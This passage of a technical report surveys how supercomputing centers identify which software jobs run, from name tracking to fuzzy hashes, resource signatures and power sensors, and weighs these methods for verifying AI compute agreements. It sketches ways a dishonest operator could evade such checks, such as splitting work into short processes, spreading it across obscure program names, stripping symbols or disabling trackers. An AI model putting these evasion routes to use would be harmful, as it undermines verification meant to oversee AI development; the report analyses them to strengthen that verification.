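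The analyst suspected that his own filter had removed some of the missing computing. To exclude background activity, he had dropped processes that ran for less than six minutes, but some scientific programs start a new short process for each step of a calculation. Without the comparison, his results would have looked nearly complete, since only 6.7% of the logged core-hours belonged to programs he could not recognize and another 1.5% to files called "a.out". If an operator divided work into pieces short enough to escape such a filter, a verifier who made the same comparison would still know how much computing was missing, though not what it was for.

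### A few large programs and a long tail

Most of the computing time on these machines goes to a small number of programs. On Blue Waters, five programs used about half of all node-hours and ten used about two-thirds. NERSC's workload became slightly more concentrated between 2014 and 2018:

| Share of NERSC's computing time | Programs in 2014 | Programs in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 10 |
| 66% | 25 | 20 |
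| 80% (2014) or 84% (2018) | 50 | 50 |
| The remaining 20% or 16% | over 600 | over 600 |

This concentration makes the first part of the work easy. In 2018, recognizing ten programs would have been enough to identify half of NERSC's computing, and recognizing 40 more would have identified another 34%. The last 16% was spread over more than 600 programs, which averaged less than 0.03% each. XSEDE's usage was similarly concentrated. Among jobs with an identified application, 64 applications accounted for 99% of the service units, so most of the 188 entries on XDMoD's reference list accounted for very little of that usage.

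The tail matters to a verifier, though, because a dishonest operator would hide work there. To conceal 5% of the use of a machine like NERSC's, the operator could spread the work over 100 program names at 0.05% each. None would come close to the top 50, where the smallest entries in 2018 had 0.3%.

A program's name can also be uninformative. One of NERSC's 50 most heavily used "codes" in 2018 was a file called b.sh, presumably somebody's script. For 25% of the workload, NERSC's staff could not tell whether it could run on GPUs. Most of this was the long tail, but it also included named programs that ranked as high as seventh.

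Even in open science, a center sometimes knows a program's name but doesn't publish it. Simakov and colleagues left proprietary programs out of their rankings because many licenses discourage performance comparisons. Their top five for XSEDE were NAMD, GROMACS, CACTUS, LAMMPS and WRF. VASP, a licensed program for modeling materials, is missing, although it made up 33% of the job mix in Gallo and colleagues' study of Stampede. It was also the most heavily used program at NERSC in 2018, with 19.8% of node-hours, and on Triolith, with 36.6% of the logged core-hours.

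### Python's share

Python's measured share depends heavily on the unit. On NERSC's machines in 2018, Python appeared in about a quarter of jobs and a quarter of projects, but Austin and colleagues attributed only 4.2% of node-hours to it, up from 0.53% in 2014. On Triolith in 2014, it accounted for 1.8% of the logged core-hours.

Even the 4.2% overstates how much calculation Python did. Two projects that shared a framework for studying plasmas accounted for 85% of those node-hours. Their Python code managed data and coordinated compiled programs that did the heavy calculation. All other Python work at NERSC used about 0.6% of node-hours.

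On XSEDE, XDMoD counted a job as named even if the record showed only the Python interpreter or charm++, a parallel programming system that NAMD and other programs use. The 39% for XSEDE therefore includes some jobs whose real application nobody had identified.

### AI's share

NERSC also measured the use of AI software, though the figures are old. In 2017, four machine-learning packages (TensorFlow, Keras, Torch and scikit-learn) together accounted for less than 0.3% of its workload. This figure is based on which package was used, so it doesn't separate training from inference. It also includes scikit-learn, which is mainly for conventional statistical methods rather than neural networks.

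The number of TensorFlow users at NERSC quadrupled between 2017 and 2018, and the center expected the workload to grow. In a 2018 survey about machine learning, 120 of 168 respondents said they used NERSC for it or wanted to. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is a poor guide to the whole user base. It does illustrate that many users can be interested in machine learning while it takes up little computing time. AI software has since become far more common, so the 0.3% figure is useful only as a starting point.

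Containers also make newer software harder to count. They grew from 1.1% of NERSC's workload in 2014 to 8% in 2018.

Caffe, an early system for neural networks, was easier to recognize because it has its own executable. XDMoD could identify it in the same way as GROMACS, which is not possible with a PyTorch script. Jones and colleagues list Caffe among the applications on the GPU nodes of Blue Waters.

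### Labels for kinds of work

Two of these studies tried to classify computing by kind of work, as an AI agreement would have to. Both tried to measure how much of it was data analysis rather than simulation, and neither succeeded.

Simakov and colleagues had no such label for individual jobs, so they classified jobs by type of machine instead. They counted every job on Gordon, a machine in San Diego, as data-intensive because Gordon was designed for that kind of work. But the performance data showed that users also ran the simulation programs NAMD, LAMMPS and GROMACS there. Data analysis may also have run on the ordinary supercomputers, and the researchers could not determine how much.

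Jones and colleagues wanted to know how widely researchers used data-analysis frameworks on Blue Waters. They knew of several projects that did such work, but could not determine the extent from their data and dropped the question. They also thought any definition they came up with would almost certainly be too simple. Staff could name the programs behind more than 90% of the computing on Blue Waters, but those names did not give Jones and colleagues the labels they needed.

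Declaring a whole data center as "inference" would repeat the Gordon problem, since the label would describe the operator's stated purpose for the machines and not what each job did. Another option is to ask users. NERSC's 2014 analysis used surveys to find which programming languages people used, while its 2018 analysis inferred them from ALTD's library records. The results mostly agreed and ranked the languages in the same order, although the survey had underestimated Fortran. Users who had no reason to lie thus gave a roughly accurate account of a simple fact about their programs. NERSC could confirm this only because it had the library records as an independent source, and none of these centers had an independent record of which jobs were training or inference.

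## Tests of identifying software from its program file

XDMoD identifies programs by file names that users choose, so it can miss a renamed program or mistake one program for another. Several researchers have therefore tried to identify programs from the contents of their files.

### Exact matches

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Identical files always produce the same hash, and with a modern function nobody can practically make two different files that share one. A center can therefore treat files with matching hashes as identical, whatever their names. It could recognize the program in many jobs this way because users often rerun the same executable with new input data, as Jakobsche and Ciorba point out in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024).

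An AI agreement could use exact matches too. The operator could let the verifier inspect a program once, and a matching hash would later show that a job used the same file. But the verifier would need to know that the hash came from the file that ran, because an operator who controlled the tracker could report the approved hash for every job.

Different hashes show only that two files differ somewhere. UMass' course notes *Contextual hashing* explain that changing a single bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash. The hash of a slightly modified GROMACS is therefore no more similar to the original's than an unrelated program's hash is. A new compiler or a different compiler setting is enough to change an executable. Narayanan (2022), in *Classifying jobs and predicting applications in HPC systems*, compared versions of the BT benchmark set up for six problem sizes, and the hashes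 of the readable text in the six files were all different. To recognize programs this way, a center would need the hash of every build of every program.

### Fuzzy hashes and the two versions of OpenMalaria

A fuzzy hash is one that stays similar when the file changes slightly. Kornblum (2006) introduced the method behind SSDeep, the tool that most of the studies below use, so that investigators could find modified copies of known files. Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti (2018), in *Beyond Precision and Recall*, describe how it works:

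1. SSDeep moves a small window along the file and calculates a number from the few bytes inside it. Whenever the number meets a set condition, SSDeep ends a piece of the file there. It adjusts the condition so that the file splits into around 64 pieces.
2. It hashes each piece and keeps only six bits of the result, which it writes as a single character.
3. It joins the characters in order to form the fuzzy hash.

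The first step makes the hash tolerant of changes. SSDeep sets the boundaries between pieces based on nearby content, so an insertion affects only the pieces around it. If it cut the file into pieces of equal length, one extra byte at the start would shift every boundary and alter every piece.

SSDeep compares two fuzzy hashes by their Damerau–Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of edits needed to turn one into the other. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a character, or swaps two neighboring ones. For example, turning KQVTA into KQTVAB takes two edits, a swap and an insertion. SSDeep converts the distance to a score from 0 (no similarity) to 100 (effectively identical). It also gives a score of 0 if the hashes share no run of seven characters, which prevents most accidental matches.

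Jakobsche and Ciorba illustrate this with versions 43.1 and 46.0 of OpenMalaria, which simulates the spread of malaria. They hashed each executable's symbol table, which lists the names of its functions and variables. Both fuzzy hashes begin with "1536:". According to Forensics Wiki's *Ssdeep*, this number is the block size, which SSDeep sets to suit the length of the input. SSDeep can compare only hashes with compatible block sizes, so the inputs must be similar in length. After the block size, the two hashes share an unbroken run of 33 characters, about half of each string, and some shorter runs, and they receive a score of 79.

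The score reflects the edits needed to turn one short string into another. Each string summarizes only the names in one version of the program, not its instructions, so the score doesn't mean the two versions have 79% of their code in common.

Hashes of whole executables are much less reliable. Pagani and colleagues randomly swapped instructions in a program with over 150,000 of them, and ten swaps were enough to reduce the average SSDeep similarity score to zero. In some cases, inserting just two instructions that did nothing had the same effect. Extra instructions can shift later parts of the file by a few bytes, and the compiler must then update every reference to those parts, so a tiny change alters bytes throughout the file. SSDeep also couldn't reliably match versions of the same small program compiled with different optimization settings.

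SSDeep never gave a positive score to two unrelated programs in the test of optimization settings. A high score is therefore good evidence that two files have something in common, but a score of zero is poor evidence that they are different programs. SSDeep performed worst of the four tools that Pagani and colleagues tested. Tlsh, another of the four, compares how often short sequences of bytes occur, and its scores stayed at 96 or above after small changes to the source code.

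A center also has to decide what score counts as a match. Narayanan tried several thresholds on a set of small benchmark programs. A threshold of 55 grouped different programs together, while 90 separated files that belonged to the same program. Narayanan chose 85 as the best by checking which groups were right, which was possible because the correct groups were already known. The same threshold might not suit other software.

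### The Fuzzy Hash Classifier

Jakobsche and Ciorba wanted to detect jobs that depart from the purpose of their allocation. They asked whether a program resembles what the user normally runs, what people normally run under that allocation, or software that nobody should run on the machine.

The Fuzzy Hash Classifier uses three SSDeep hashes of each executable, taken from the whole file, its readable text, and its function and variable names. It measures how similar each hash is to those of known programs. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees, then chooses a label. If its confidence is below a threshold, the label is "unknown".

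Jakobsche and Ciorba collected 5,333 executables from sciCORE, the computing center of the University of Basel. The files belonged to 92 classes, each covering all versions of one software package, such as OpenMalaria. They withheld 19 whole classes from training, so the correct label for those files was "unknown", and divided the files in the other 73 classes between training and testing. The test set had 2,645 files, including 852 from the withheld classes.

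They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. For any label, precision is the share of files given that label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share that received the label among all files that should have.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The label "unknown" had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.83. The macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, was 0.90.

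For checking declarations, the recall of 0.75 matters more than the 90%. It means that the classifier gave a known program's name to about a quarter of the files from programs absent from its training data. This error would let an operator's new program pass as a familiar one. Macro F1 barely reflects the problem because it weights every label equally, so the "unknown" label, with 852 test files, counts no more than any of the several packages with only one.

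Some of these errors came from inconsistent labels. Jakobsche and Ciorba took the correct labels from file paths, and the center had installed one package under both "Augustus" and "AUGUSTUS". One spelling was among the known classes and the other among the withheld ones, so the classifier was often marked wrong for recognizing the program. But the withheld spelling covered only 36 files. Even if the classifier mislabeled all of them, it must still have mislabeled more than a fifth of the other withheld files. Raising the confidence threshold would catch more unknown programs, but it would also mistakenly flag more known programs as unknown.

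The files were also easier to identify than those in users' own directories. Staff had installed all of them, with at least three versions of each package, so the classifier had usually been trained on another version of the program it was given. Jakobsche and Ciorba also excluded any executable without a symbol table, which lists function and variable names. These names accounted for 79% of the weight in the classifier's decisions, compared with 7% for the hash of the whole file. Developers can strip the names from an executable without affecting how it runs, and the classifier cannot handle stripped files.

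### Function names on a working machine

*Analysis of software package usage* (Shaikhislamov and Voevodin, 2021) describes a test on programs that users actually ran on Lomonosov-2, a supercomputer at Moscow State University. The system extracted the function and variable names from each job's executable and used Doc2Vec, a language-processing method, to turn them into a list of numbers. If that list was close enough to a known program's list, the system labeled the job with that program's name. It ran alongside XALT, and administrators received a daily email listing the packages that either tool had found.

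Between January and May 2021, adding this method increased the number of jobs with an identified package by about 80% over XALT alone. The gain varied widely between packages:

| Package | Jobs found by XALT | Jobs found by function names | Jobs found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROMACS | 4,334 | 4,828 | 6,072 |
| CP2K | 818 | 4,778 | 4,860 |
| MOLPRO | 973 | 0 | 973 |

XALT had missed jobs because users renamed files or built their own copies, and sometimes because it failed to process a job. The new method found no MOLPRO jobs because it couldn't extract function names from that program's executable. It also missed jobs when it lacked permission to read a file or when the file changed before processing.

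Together, the two methods identified a package in only about 22% of the 125,000 jobs, though those identified jobs used 45.6% of the CPU hours. Much of the rest may have been custom code. Shaikhislamov and Voevodin sometimes made progress by grouping similar unlabeled files. They identified one group as XAMG, a package the system had no record of, but could not identify another.

It is also hard to know how many of the new labels were right. The method agreed with XALT more than 90% of the time, but that comparison leaves out the additional jobs, because XALT had no label for them.

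### The SIREN trial on LUMI

SIREN combines fuzzy hashing with a tracker. Like XALT, it loads a small library into each program as the program starts. It then sends what it finds over the network to a central database without waiting for confirmation. A network fault therefore cannot delay the user's program, but the center may lose some data.

The trial took place on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, from December 11, 2024, to March 7, 2025. Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs, which started about 2.3 million processes (a process is one running copy of a program). *SIREN* reports that about 0.02% of the jobs, or roughly three, had fields missing because of lost messages. This figure excludes any process whose messages were all lost, because it would have left no record.

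The volunteers were a small part of LUMI's roughly 200 monthly users, and they decided which of their work SIREN recorded. In *Application Fingerprinting*, the call for participants, Jakobsche (2025) explained that volunteers could load the SIREN module for a few runs or leave it on for longer, and could unload it to stop tracking new runs. People who mainly used containers could not take part because SIREN did not work inside them. LUMI's *Singularity* recommends containers for packaging Python installations, so the trial probably left out much Python software, including AI software.

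The sample was also uneven. One volunteer submitted 88% of the jobs, and these ran only standard system commands, such as those for creating directories and deleting files. Only 9,042 processes came from programs in users' own directories, the kind of program that centers find hardest to identify.

SIREN's developers first tried ordinary name matching on those programs, and it worked for all but 17 processes. But more than half of the 9,042 processes had the label "miniconda", a version of Conda. That label shows where a program came from but not what it did.

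The 17 unnamed processes came from one user and had uninformative file names and paths. The developers compared one of the files with the named programs, using six fuzzy hashes. Three were the same kinds that the Fuzzy Hash Classifier uses, and the others covered the loaded modules, the libraries and the compilers. The closest matches were all copies of ICON, a weather and climate model. A selection of them shows how the scores varied:

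| Known ICON file | Whole file | Readable text | Function and variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second closest | 83 | 90 | 100 |
| Fifth closest | 0 | 85 | 82 |
| Ninth closest | 0 | 69 | 82 |

The libraries were also evidence that the program was ICON, since they included one for climate simulation and two for storing scientific data. The identification is convincing, but the case was easy because the closest match scored 100 on every hash. The two files were effectively identical, so a cryptographic hash would probably have found the match too.

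The other ICON files are better evidence for fuzzy hashing. One user ran 175 different ICON executables in 64 jobs, whereas two GROMACS users shared a single executable for 2,104 processes. One exact hash is enough to track that copy of GROMACS, but a center would need 175 to track the ICON executables, plus another after each rebuild. The lower rows of the table show that function names and readable text can link two builds even when the hashes of the whole files have nothing in common.

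### Python scripts and packages

SIREN handles Python differently because the executable that runs is only the interpreter, not the user's script. It records the script's size, owner and timestamps, and a fuzzy hash of its text. It doesn't store the text, so a center can see that two scripts are similar without reading either. To find imported packages, SIREN lists the files that the interpreter has mapped into memory, which include the compiled parts of packages such as NumPy.

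The script hashes add information that a record of the interpreter lacks. In the trial, 14,884 Python 3.6 processes ran only six different scripts, while 30 Python 3.10 processes ran 27. A center could use the hashes to tell whether a user was repeating the same work or trying something new.

However, SIREN applies these rules only to Python interpreters in system directories. If a user installs Python in her own directory, as in the earlier example of train.py, SIREN treats it as an ordinary user program. It would still record the files mapped into memory, probably including PyTorch, but it would compute the fuzzy hash from the interpreter. Many of the "miniconda" processes may have been like this.

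### New, disguised and dual-purpose programs

These studies show that a center can often recognize a different version of a program it already knows when nobody is trying to prevent it. At Basel, staff had installed the files, the people on LUMI had volunteered, and the users in Moscow had no evident reason to hide which package they ran. Jakobsche and Ciorba note that their data contained no malicious or illicit software.

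An operator with something to hide could strip out the function names, which the classifier relied on most. A verifier that treated every stripped file as suspicious would also flag ordinary scientific software that lacks readable names, as in the MOLPRO jobs. The operator could also compress or scramble the program's code. Pagani and colleagues did not test such methods because these methods destroy the similarity that fuzzy hashes measure.

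A developer may also be able to make one program look like another. For example, they could add the function names of GROMACS to a program that trains AI models, without calling those functions. None of these studies tested this, but a classifier that depends so heavily on names seems vulnerable to it. Checking the libraries and the rest of the file might reveal the trick.

A fuzzy hash can only link a program to something already in the collection, so an original program can at best be labeled "unknown", even if no one has tried to disguise it. AI developers write much of their own code and change it often, so an honest AI company could produce more unknown files than a verifier could investigate.

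Even if the verifier could identify every file with certainty, it could not always tell what a run was doing. A single PyTorch script can train a model or run a finished one, depending on an option the user types when starting it, and its hash would be the same either way. Even a script that only trains can read the model's size from a separate settings file, so the same code could train a small model that an agreement allows or a large one that it forbids. Narayanan mentions a milder version of this problem, in which some scientific programs behave very differently depending on their input. To tell such runs apart, the verifier would need evidence of the options, settings and data in each run, or of what the chips did during it.

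## Tests of identifying software from its resource use

Performance records are evidence of what a run did, because a program uses processors, memory and storage whatever its file is called. Several studies have used these records to identify programs, often with accuracy above 90%. That accuracy was mostly for programs with examples in the training data, and results for unfamiliar programs are much less useful.

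### From readings to a signature

For a counter, such as the number of instructions a processor has completed, the job's total is the reading after the job minus the reading before it. Memory use rises and falls, so its figures come from the samples that TACC_Stats takes during the job. For each sample, Simakov and colleagues calculate:

memory per core = (total − free − file cache − kernel tables) / number of cores

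The subtraction removes some of the memory that Linux itself uses. A job that starts and finishes between two samples has no memory figure.

XDMoD then averages the readings over all the job's nodes and its whole duration, producing one row of numbers per job. The rows Gallo and colleagues used included memory, arithmetic operations, traffic to disks and between nodes, and processor clock ticks per instruction. A program that often waits for data from memory needs more ticks per instruction than one that finds its data in the processor's cache. Some columns showed how unevenly the nodes shared the load, measured as the standard deviation across nodes divided by the mean.

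A classifier learns from jobs whose program is already known. Gallo and colleagues mainly used a support vector machine, which treats each job as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement and looks for the boundaries that separate the programs by the widest margin. It can also estimate the probability that a job ran each program.

Without a confidence threshold, the classifier labels every job as some program in its training data, even if the job ran something else. With a threshold of 0.8, it labels a job as NAMD if it gives NAMD a probability of 0.86, but leaves a job with 0.45 for NAMD and 0.40 for GROMACS unlabeled.

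A new program can still pass the threshold. The probabilities are divided among the known programs, so a high one can mean only that a job is more like NAMD than like the others. Jakobsche and Ciorba also warn that new inputs and interference from the rest of the system can change a known program's resource use enough to change its label.

### 200,000 jobs on Stampede

Gallo and colleagues trained their classifier on 100,000 Stampede jobs from 2014 and tested it on another 100,000, which came from 20 applications. It correctly identified the application for 96,686 of the test jobs (97%).

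In 1,262 of the errors, the classifier labeled another program's job as VASP. VASP accounted for about a third of the test jobs, so it was a good guess in doubtful cases, but this made the classifier less accurate on rarer programs. It recognized 98.7% of VASP jobs, compared with 83% for GADGET, which simulates the formation of galaxies, and 77% for Python. It also confused programs that do similar work, such as GROMACS and LAMMPS, which both simulate molecules.

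The "correct" labels came from file paths that Lariat recorded. The 97% therefore measures agreement between two methods, and some of the disagreements may not be errors. For example, the classifier labeled 53 jobs as NAMD that Lariat apparently labeled as charm++, which NAMD is built on.

Memory use and processor behavior were the most informative measurements, while traffic between nodes added very little. Five measurements were enough for 90% accuracy:

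- memory used
- how much memory use varied between nodes
- clock ticks per instruction
- clock ticks per load from the processor's cache
- the share of processor time spent in the operating system

A very different set of five measurements, including disk reads and network variation, did about as well. Much of the information in the record is evidently duplicated, so a user who disguised one measurement might still be recognizable from the others.

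Gallo and colleagues also grouped the applications into 12 broad types. The overall success rate was again 97%, but it varied widely between types:

| Type of application | Jobs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics | 111,102 | 98.7% |
| Quantum chemistry of extended systems | 120,236 | 98.3% |
| Fluid dynamics | 10,405 | 90.6% |
| Astrophysics | 8,200 | 87.0% |
| Mathematics | 766 | 73.7% |
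| Python | 2,041 | 65.7% |

The paper attributes the poor results to types with too few jobs to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier got 91% of Matlab jobs right with only 125 of them. It probably did badly on Python because Python jobs do many kinds of work and so share no single pattern. The label "PyTorch" would have some of the same problem.

Gallo and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell successful jobs from failed ones, using each job's exit code as the label. The classifiers learned the training examples well but did poorly on new jobs. An exit code usually reflects the last command in the user's script, which may be a trivial cleanup step, and they concluded that the measurements did not contain the information needed. A classifier can predict a label for new jobs only if the measurements differ with the label. Success at telling VASP from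 NAMD is therefore weak evidence that the same measurements would separate training from inference.

Signatures also don't transfer easily between machines. Gallo and colleagues applied classifiers trained on one machine to another and reported limited success. Measurements of how a job changed over time worked better than averages, which is unsurprising, since average memory use and clock ticks depend heavily on the hardware. A center that buys a new machine would probably need to collect a new set of labeled runs. A verifier would probably need to do the same for each type of chip, and would also need some assurance that the labels were true.

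### What the unmatched jobs were

At a threshold of about 0.8, the classifier could identify the software for at most about 20% of the jobs that lacked a software name (238,929 unmatched and 475,280 unrecorded). It had identified the software for more than 85% of the test jobs, even at the stricter threshold of 0.9. It did only slightly better when sorting the jobs without names into the 12 broad types.

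Simakov and colleagues later drew a much stronger conclusion from this work. They wrote that 80–90% of the unmatched jobs "were in fact custom user code" and that the other 10–20% were community codes that XDMoD's name matching had missed. Their only source is Gallo and colleagues, who report no check of what the programs were, such as opening the executables or asking users. The classifier had no "custom code" label. Gallo and colleagues presumed that custom code was the reason for its low confidence.

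The low confidence supports the narrower claim that XDMoD's name matching missed relatively few ordinary runs of popular programs. If the 20 known applications behaved in the unmatched jobs as they did in the test, the classifier would have named at least 85% of the unmatched jobs that ran them. It named at most about 20% of all unmatched jobs, so no more than about 24% (0.20 / 0.85) could have run one of those applications.

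Besides custom code, the other three-quarters or more could include community codes outside the 20, or familiar programs running in unfamiliar ways, such as a brief test on a tiny input or a script that runs several programs in turn.

Low confidence from the classifier shows that a job differs from the training examples, but not why. Its confidence was about as low for the unrecorded jobs as for the unmatched ones, but Lariat had missed the unrecorded jobs because of how users started their programs, not because of who wrote the programs. A mostly idle interactive session would look unlike a normal VASP job even if the user was running VASP.

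The generic file names of many unmatched jobs are better evidence. Custom code is still the most likely explanation for most unmatched jobs, but the 80–90% figure was inferred rather than measured. Staff could have tested it by examining the executables behind a few hundred randomly chosen jobs.

Simakov and colleagues' finding that many custom codes need a lot of memory depends on the assumption that unmatched jobs ran custom code. An AI verifier who made the same assumption would be making a more serious mistake, because they would be treating their own failure to recognize a job as an innocent explanation for it.

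### How many labels would be wrong

If the 3% error rate held for all 969,641 named jobs on Stampede in 2014, the classifier would mislabel about 29,000 of them, or 80 a day. The true number would probably be higher, since the test covered only 20 of the 121 applications on the center's list and the classifier did worse on rare ones.

Suppose an operator declares the program behind each of these jobs and a verifier compares the declarations with the classifier's labels. Even if every declaration is true, the verifier gets 80 mismatches a day. If 100 of the year's declarations are false and the comparison exposes 97 of them, the verifier also gets about 29,000 false alarms that year, so only about one mismatch in 300 comes from a false declaration.

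With a threshold, the verifier could avoid many of these errors, but more jobs would go unlabeled. At a threshold of 0.9, up to 15% of the named jobs, or about 145,000, would lose their labels. Even at 0.8, at least about 570,000 of the unmatched and unrecorded jobs would have no label. That is roughly 20 times the number of mislabeled jobs, so explaining the unlabeled jobs would be by far the larger task.

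The verifier could reduce the work by checking the largest jobs first. On Blue Waters, the largest 3% of jobs used most of the computing time. If the same was true on Stampede, and the error rate for those jobs matched the overall rate, checking them would have produced about 900 mismatches a year, which a small team could investigate. Gallo and colleagues don't report accuracy by job size or computing time, so the error rate for the largest jobs is unknown.

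### Unfamiliar programs on Volta

In *Taxonomist* (2018), Ates, Tuncer and colleagues tested unfamiliar programs directly. They used Volta, a 52-node Cray machine at Sandia National Laboratories, where monitoring software collected 721 measurements from every node every second. They discarded the first and last 40 seconds of each run and summarized each measurement with 11 statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation and several percentiles. This gave up to 7,931 numbers per node.

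The training programs were 11 benchmarks and simplified scientific applications, each run with three or four different inputs. Each program had its own classifier, trained to distinguish it from the rest. The best version used random forests and measured confidence as the share of decision trees that agreed. If no program reached the confidence threshold, the label was "unknown".

To set the threshold, they removed each program from the training data in turn and checked whether the system labeled it unknown. They also removed one input at a time and checked whether the system still identified the program. If the threshold was too low, the system would match unknown programs to known ones, and if it was too high, it would label known programs unknown when they ran on new inputs. The best compromise was 0.75, which gave mostly good results in both tests. The main exceptions were BT and SP,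 two equation solvers that behave similarly. When either was missing from the training data, the system tended to identify it as the other.

These scores are slightly inflated because Ates and colleagues chose the threshold using the same programs. They then tested the system on programs they had not used to choose it. They ran five cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker, and also used records of 58,366 ordinary jobs that 28 users had run over six months. The system should have labeled all of these "unknown", and it almost always did.

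This shows that the system rarely mistakes an outside program for one of its 11. But a system that labeled everything unknown would have scored perfectly on this part of the test, and the system gave the miners the same label as six months of legitimate work. If Volta's staff had investigated every unknown job, they would have investigated nearly all their users. To make the label useful as an alarm, they would have to train the system on most of what those users normally run.

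*An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition* (2021) reports faster recognition, with F-scores above 95% using a single measurement from the first two minutes of each run. Its test data also came from repeated runs of a fixed set of applications.

### Repeated runs on Mira

The highest accuracy on real users' work was achieved on Mira, a supercomputer at Argonne with 49,152 nodes. A job on Mira could launch several programs, and Argonne called each launch a task. *Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) described each task with seven numbers: the share of run time spent on communication between processes, the share spent on one type of file access, two rates of arithmetic, two rates of memory access, and the number of processes per node.

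The study used 127,585 tasks from 2018. Each task was labeled with the name of its executable if that was one of the 20 most common, which covered 94.9% of tasks, and as "other" if not. A classifier trained on a random 70% of the tasks correctly labeled 99.5% of the remaining 30%.

The random split made the test easier. Mira's jobs averaged at least six tasks each, so the training data probably contained near-identical tasks from the same jobs as many of the test tasks. It would have been fairer to train the classifier on the early months of the year and test it on the later ones. The classifier may also have learned users' habits, since users choose settings such as the number of processes per node. When Liu and colleagues plotted the tasks, the clusters matched user names about as well as they matched executable names.

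The classifier's training data included examples of the less common executables labeled "Other", so that category did not represent unknown programs either. No test used a program absent from the training data.

The measurements came from Autoperf, a library that Argonne enabled by default but that users could turn off. It had records for only about 22% of the tasks on Mira between 2016 and 2019. It missed programs that didn't use MPI and those that ended without MPI's normal closing step. Liu and colleagues also mention anecdotal evidence that some of the heaviest users disabled it because they worried it would slow their programs. One example was the users of HACC, a program that used about 4% of Mira's hours each year. These users had nothing to hide, but their work was missing from the data. An operator could also give concern about slowdowns as a reason for turning off a verifier's software.

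In *Log-Based Identification, Classification, and Behavior Prediction of HPC Applications* (2020), Lewis, Liu and colleagues tried to remove this dependence on Autoperf. They used 12 built-in processor counters of events such as cache misses and floating-point operations, and divided each count by the run time. Accuracy was 99.1%, precision 96.7% and recall 96.3%. Other tools can read these counters with little overhead, but the readings in this test still came from Autoperf's files, so the data had the same gaps.

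They also used the counters to predict whether a job spent most of its time on calculation, communication or file access. The classifier was right for 96.5% of jobs, but always answering "calculation" would have been right for about 78%, so the improvement is smaller than the 96.5% suggests. Predicting behavior is closer to what an AI agreement needs than predicting a program's name, since training and inference are also types of behavior.

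Both Argonne studies suggest using signatures to check whether projects use their allocations for the work they proposed. Lewis and colleagues write that auditors could do this independently. Neither study tried this check, which would have required comparing real proposals with real jobs.

### One current sensor for 36 nodes

All these methods rely on software running on the machine being checked. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) instead used a sensor on the power supply. The sensor recorded the total current of a rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory 120 times per second.

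They ran 12 benchmark programs 50 times each, with the same input every time. They cut each recording into two-second windows and grouped the windows in fours, and a random forest labeled each group from features of the current's pattern. Two programs finished too quickly to use. These are the results for the other ten when each had the rack to itself:

| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
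| AMG, GTC and MINIFE | 100% | 100% |
| BT | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| LU | 89.2% | 100% |
| SP | 94.3% | 84.0% |
| MG | 100% | 54.5% |
| EP | 51.1% | 76.2% |
| CG | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| IS | 17.0% | 100% |

The method worked best for programs that drew a lot of current or had a distinctive rhythm. It missed nearly all the CG samples, often labeling them as EP, whose current is almost constant. It labeled every IS sample correctly, but about five out of six samples it labeled as IS were other programs.

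A rack usually runs several jobs at once, so Copos and Peisert also tested mixtures of programs. They created these by adding recordings together, which is reasonable because the currents of separate nodes add up. Accuracy fell as they added programs, but more for some programs than for others. They could still identify MINIFE with about 93% precision and recall when ten other programs were running, while results for SP became much worse. A large AI training run would draw a lot of current, so it might remain visible in such a mixture, though the rack they tested had no GPUs.

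The classifier had no "unknown" label and could identify only programs from its training data. Copos and Peisert didn't consider this a critical limitation, because a few programs account for most of the work at a typical center. They also left deliberate evasion out of their study. They suggested that deviations from known signatures could reveal misuse, but their experiments included no unfamiliar program to test this.

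### Telling neural networks apart

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, applied the same idea to AI jobs on GPUs. They collected 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster, each training one of 26 versions of common neural networks. These included ResNet, which classifies images, and BERT, which processes text. The task was to identify the network from 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors, which measured utilization, memory, temperature and power.

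Each minute contained 540 readings from each sensor, or 3,780 numbers. The best method reduced these to 28 that describe how much each sensor varied and how each pair of sensors varied together. Using these, a random forest identified the network 93.0% of the time from a minute in the middle of the run, but only 81.8% from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data. A verifier that could take only brief readings should therefore take them well into a run.

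The 93% may be somewhat too high. Jobs that used several GPUs produced a separate series of readings for each GPU, so the 3,430 jobs became about 18,000 entries. If Tang and colleagues split the entries at random, series from the same job would have appeared in both the training and test data.

These baseline tests had no "unknown" category, so the classifier would have labeled a new network as one of the networks in the collection. Every job in the collection was a training run, so the classifier learned to distinguish between networks during training but had no examples of inference.

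## Known cases of misuse and mislabelling

A center's records can be wrong or missing for several reasons. Users accidentally create wrong labels when they give programs meaningless names or copy old scripts. Some centers let users switch a tracker off, so a missing record may be permitted. A few people have also deliberately used research computers for their own profit, usually to mine cryptocurrency. A verifier who saw only the records could easily mistake one of these situations for another.

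### Accidental mislabelling

A name like "a.out" or "my_job" is uninformative, and Jakobsche and Ciorba point out that it becomes misleading when a user gives it to several different programs. For example, a student might compile and run a fluid simulation on Monday, then overwrite it on Tuesday with an image-processing program compiled in the same directory under the same default name. Both jobs would have the same path and look like two runs of one program, and anyone who opened the file on Wednesday to identify Monday's job would find the wrong program. If a tracker took a hash during each job, staff could tell that the file had changed, but not what the first program was.

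Job scripts cause similar errors because researchers often copy a colleague's script and change only the lines they need to. The copy may keep the old job name and commands that load modules the new job doesn't use. A biologist who borrowed a script from a machine-learning group might appear to be using PyTorch. *SIREN* lists copied scripts among the reasons why loaded modules don't reliably show which software is in use. Centers also load some modules by default, and loading one module can load others that it depends on.

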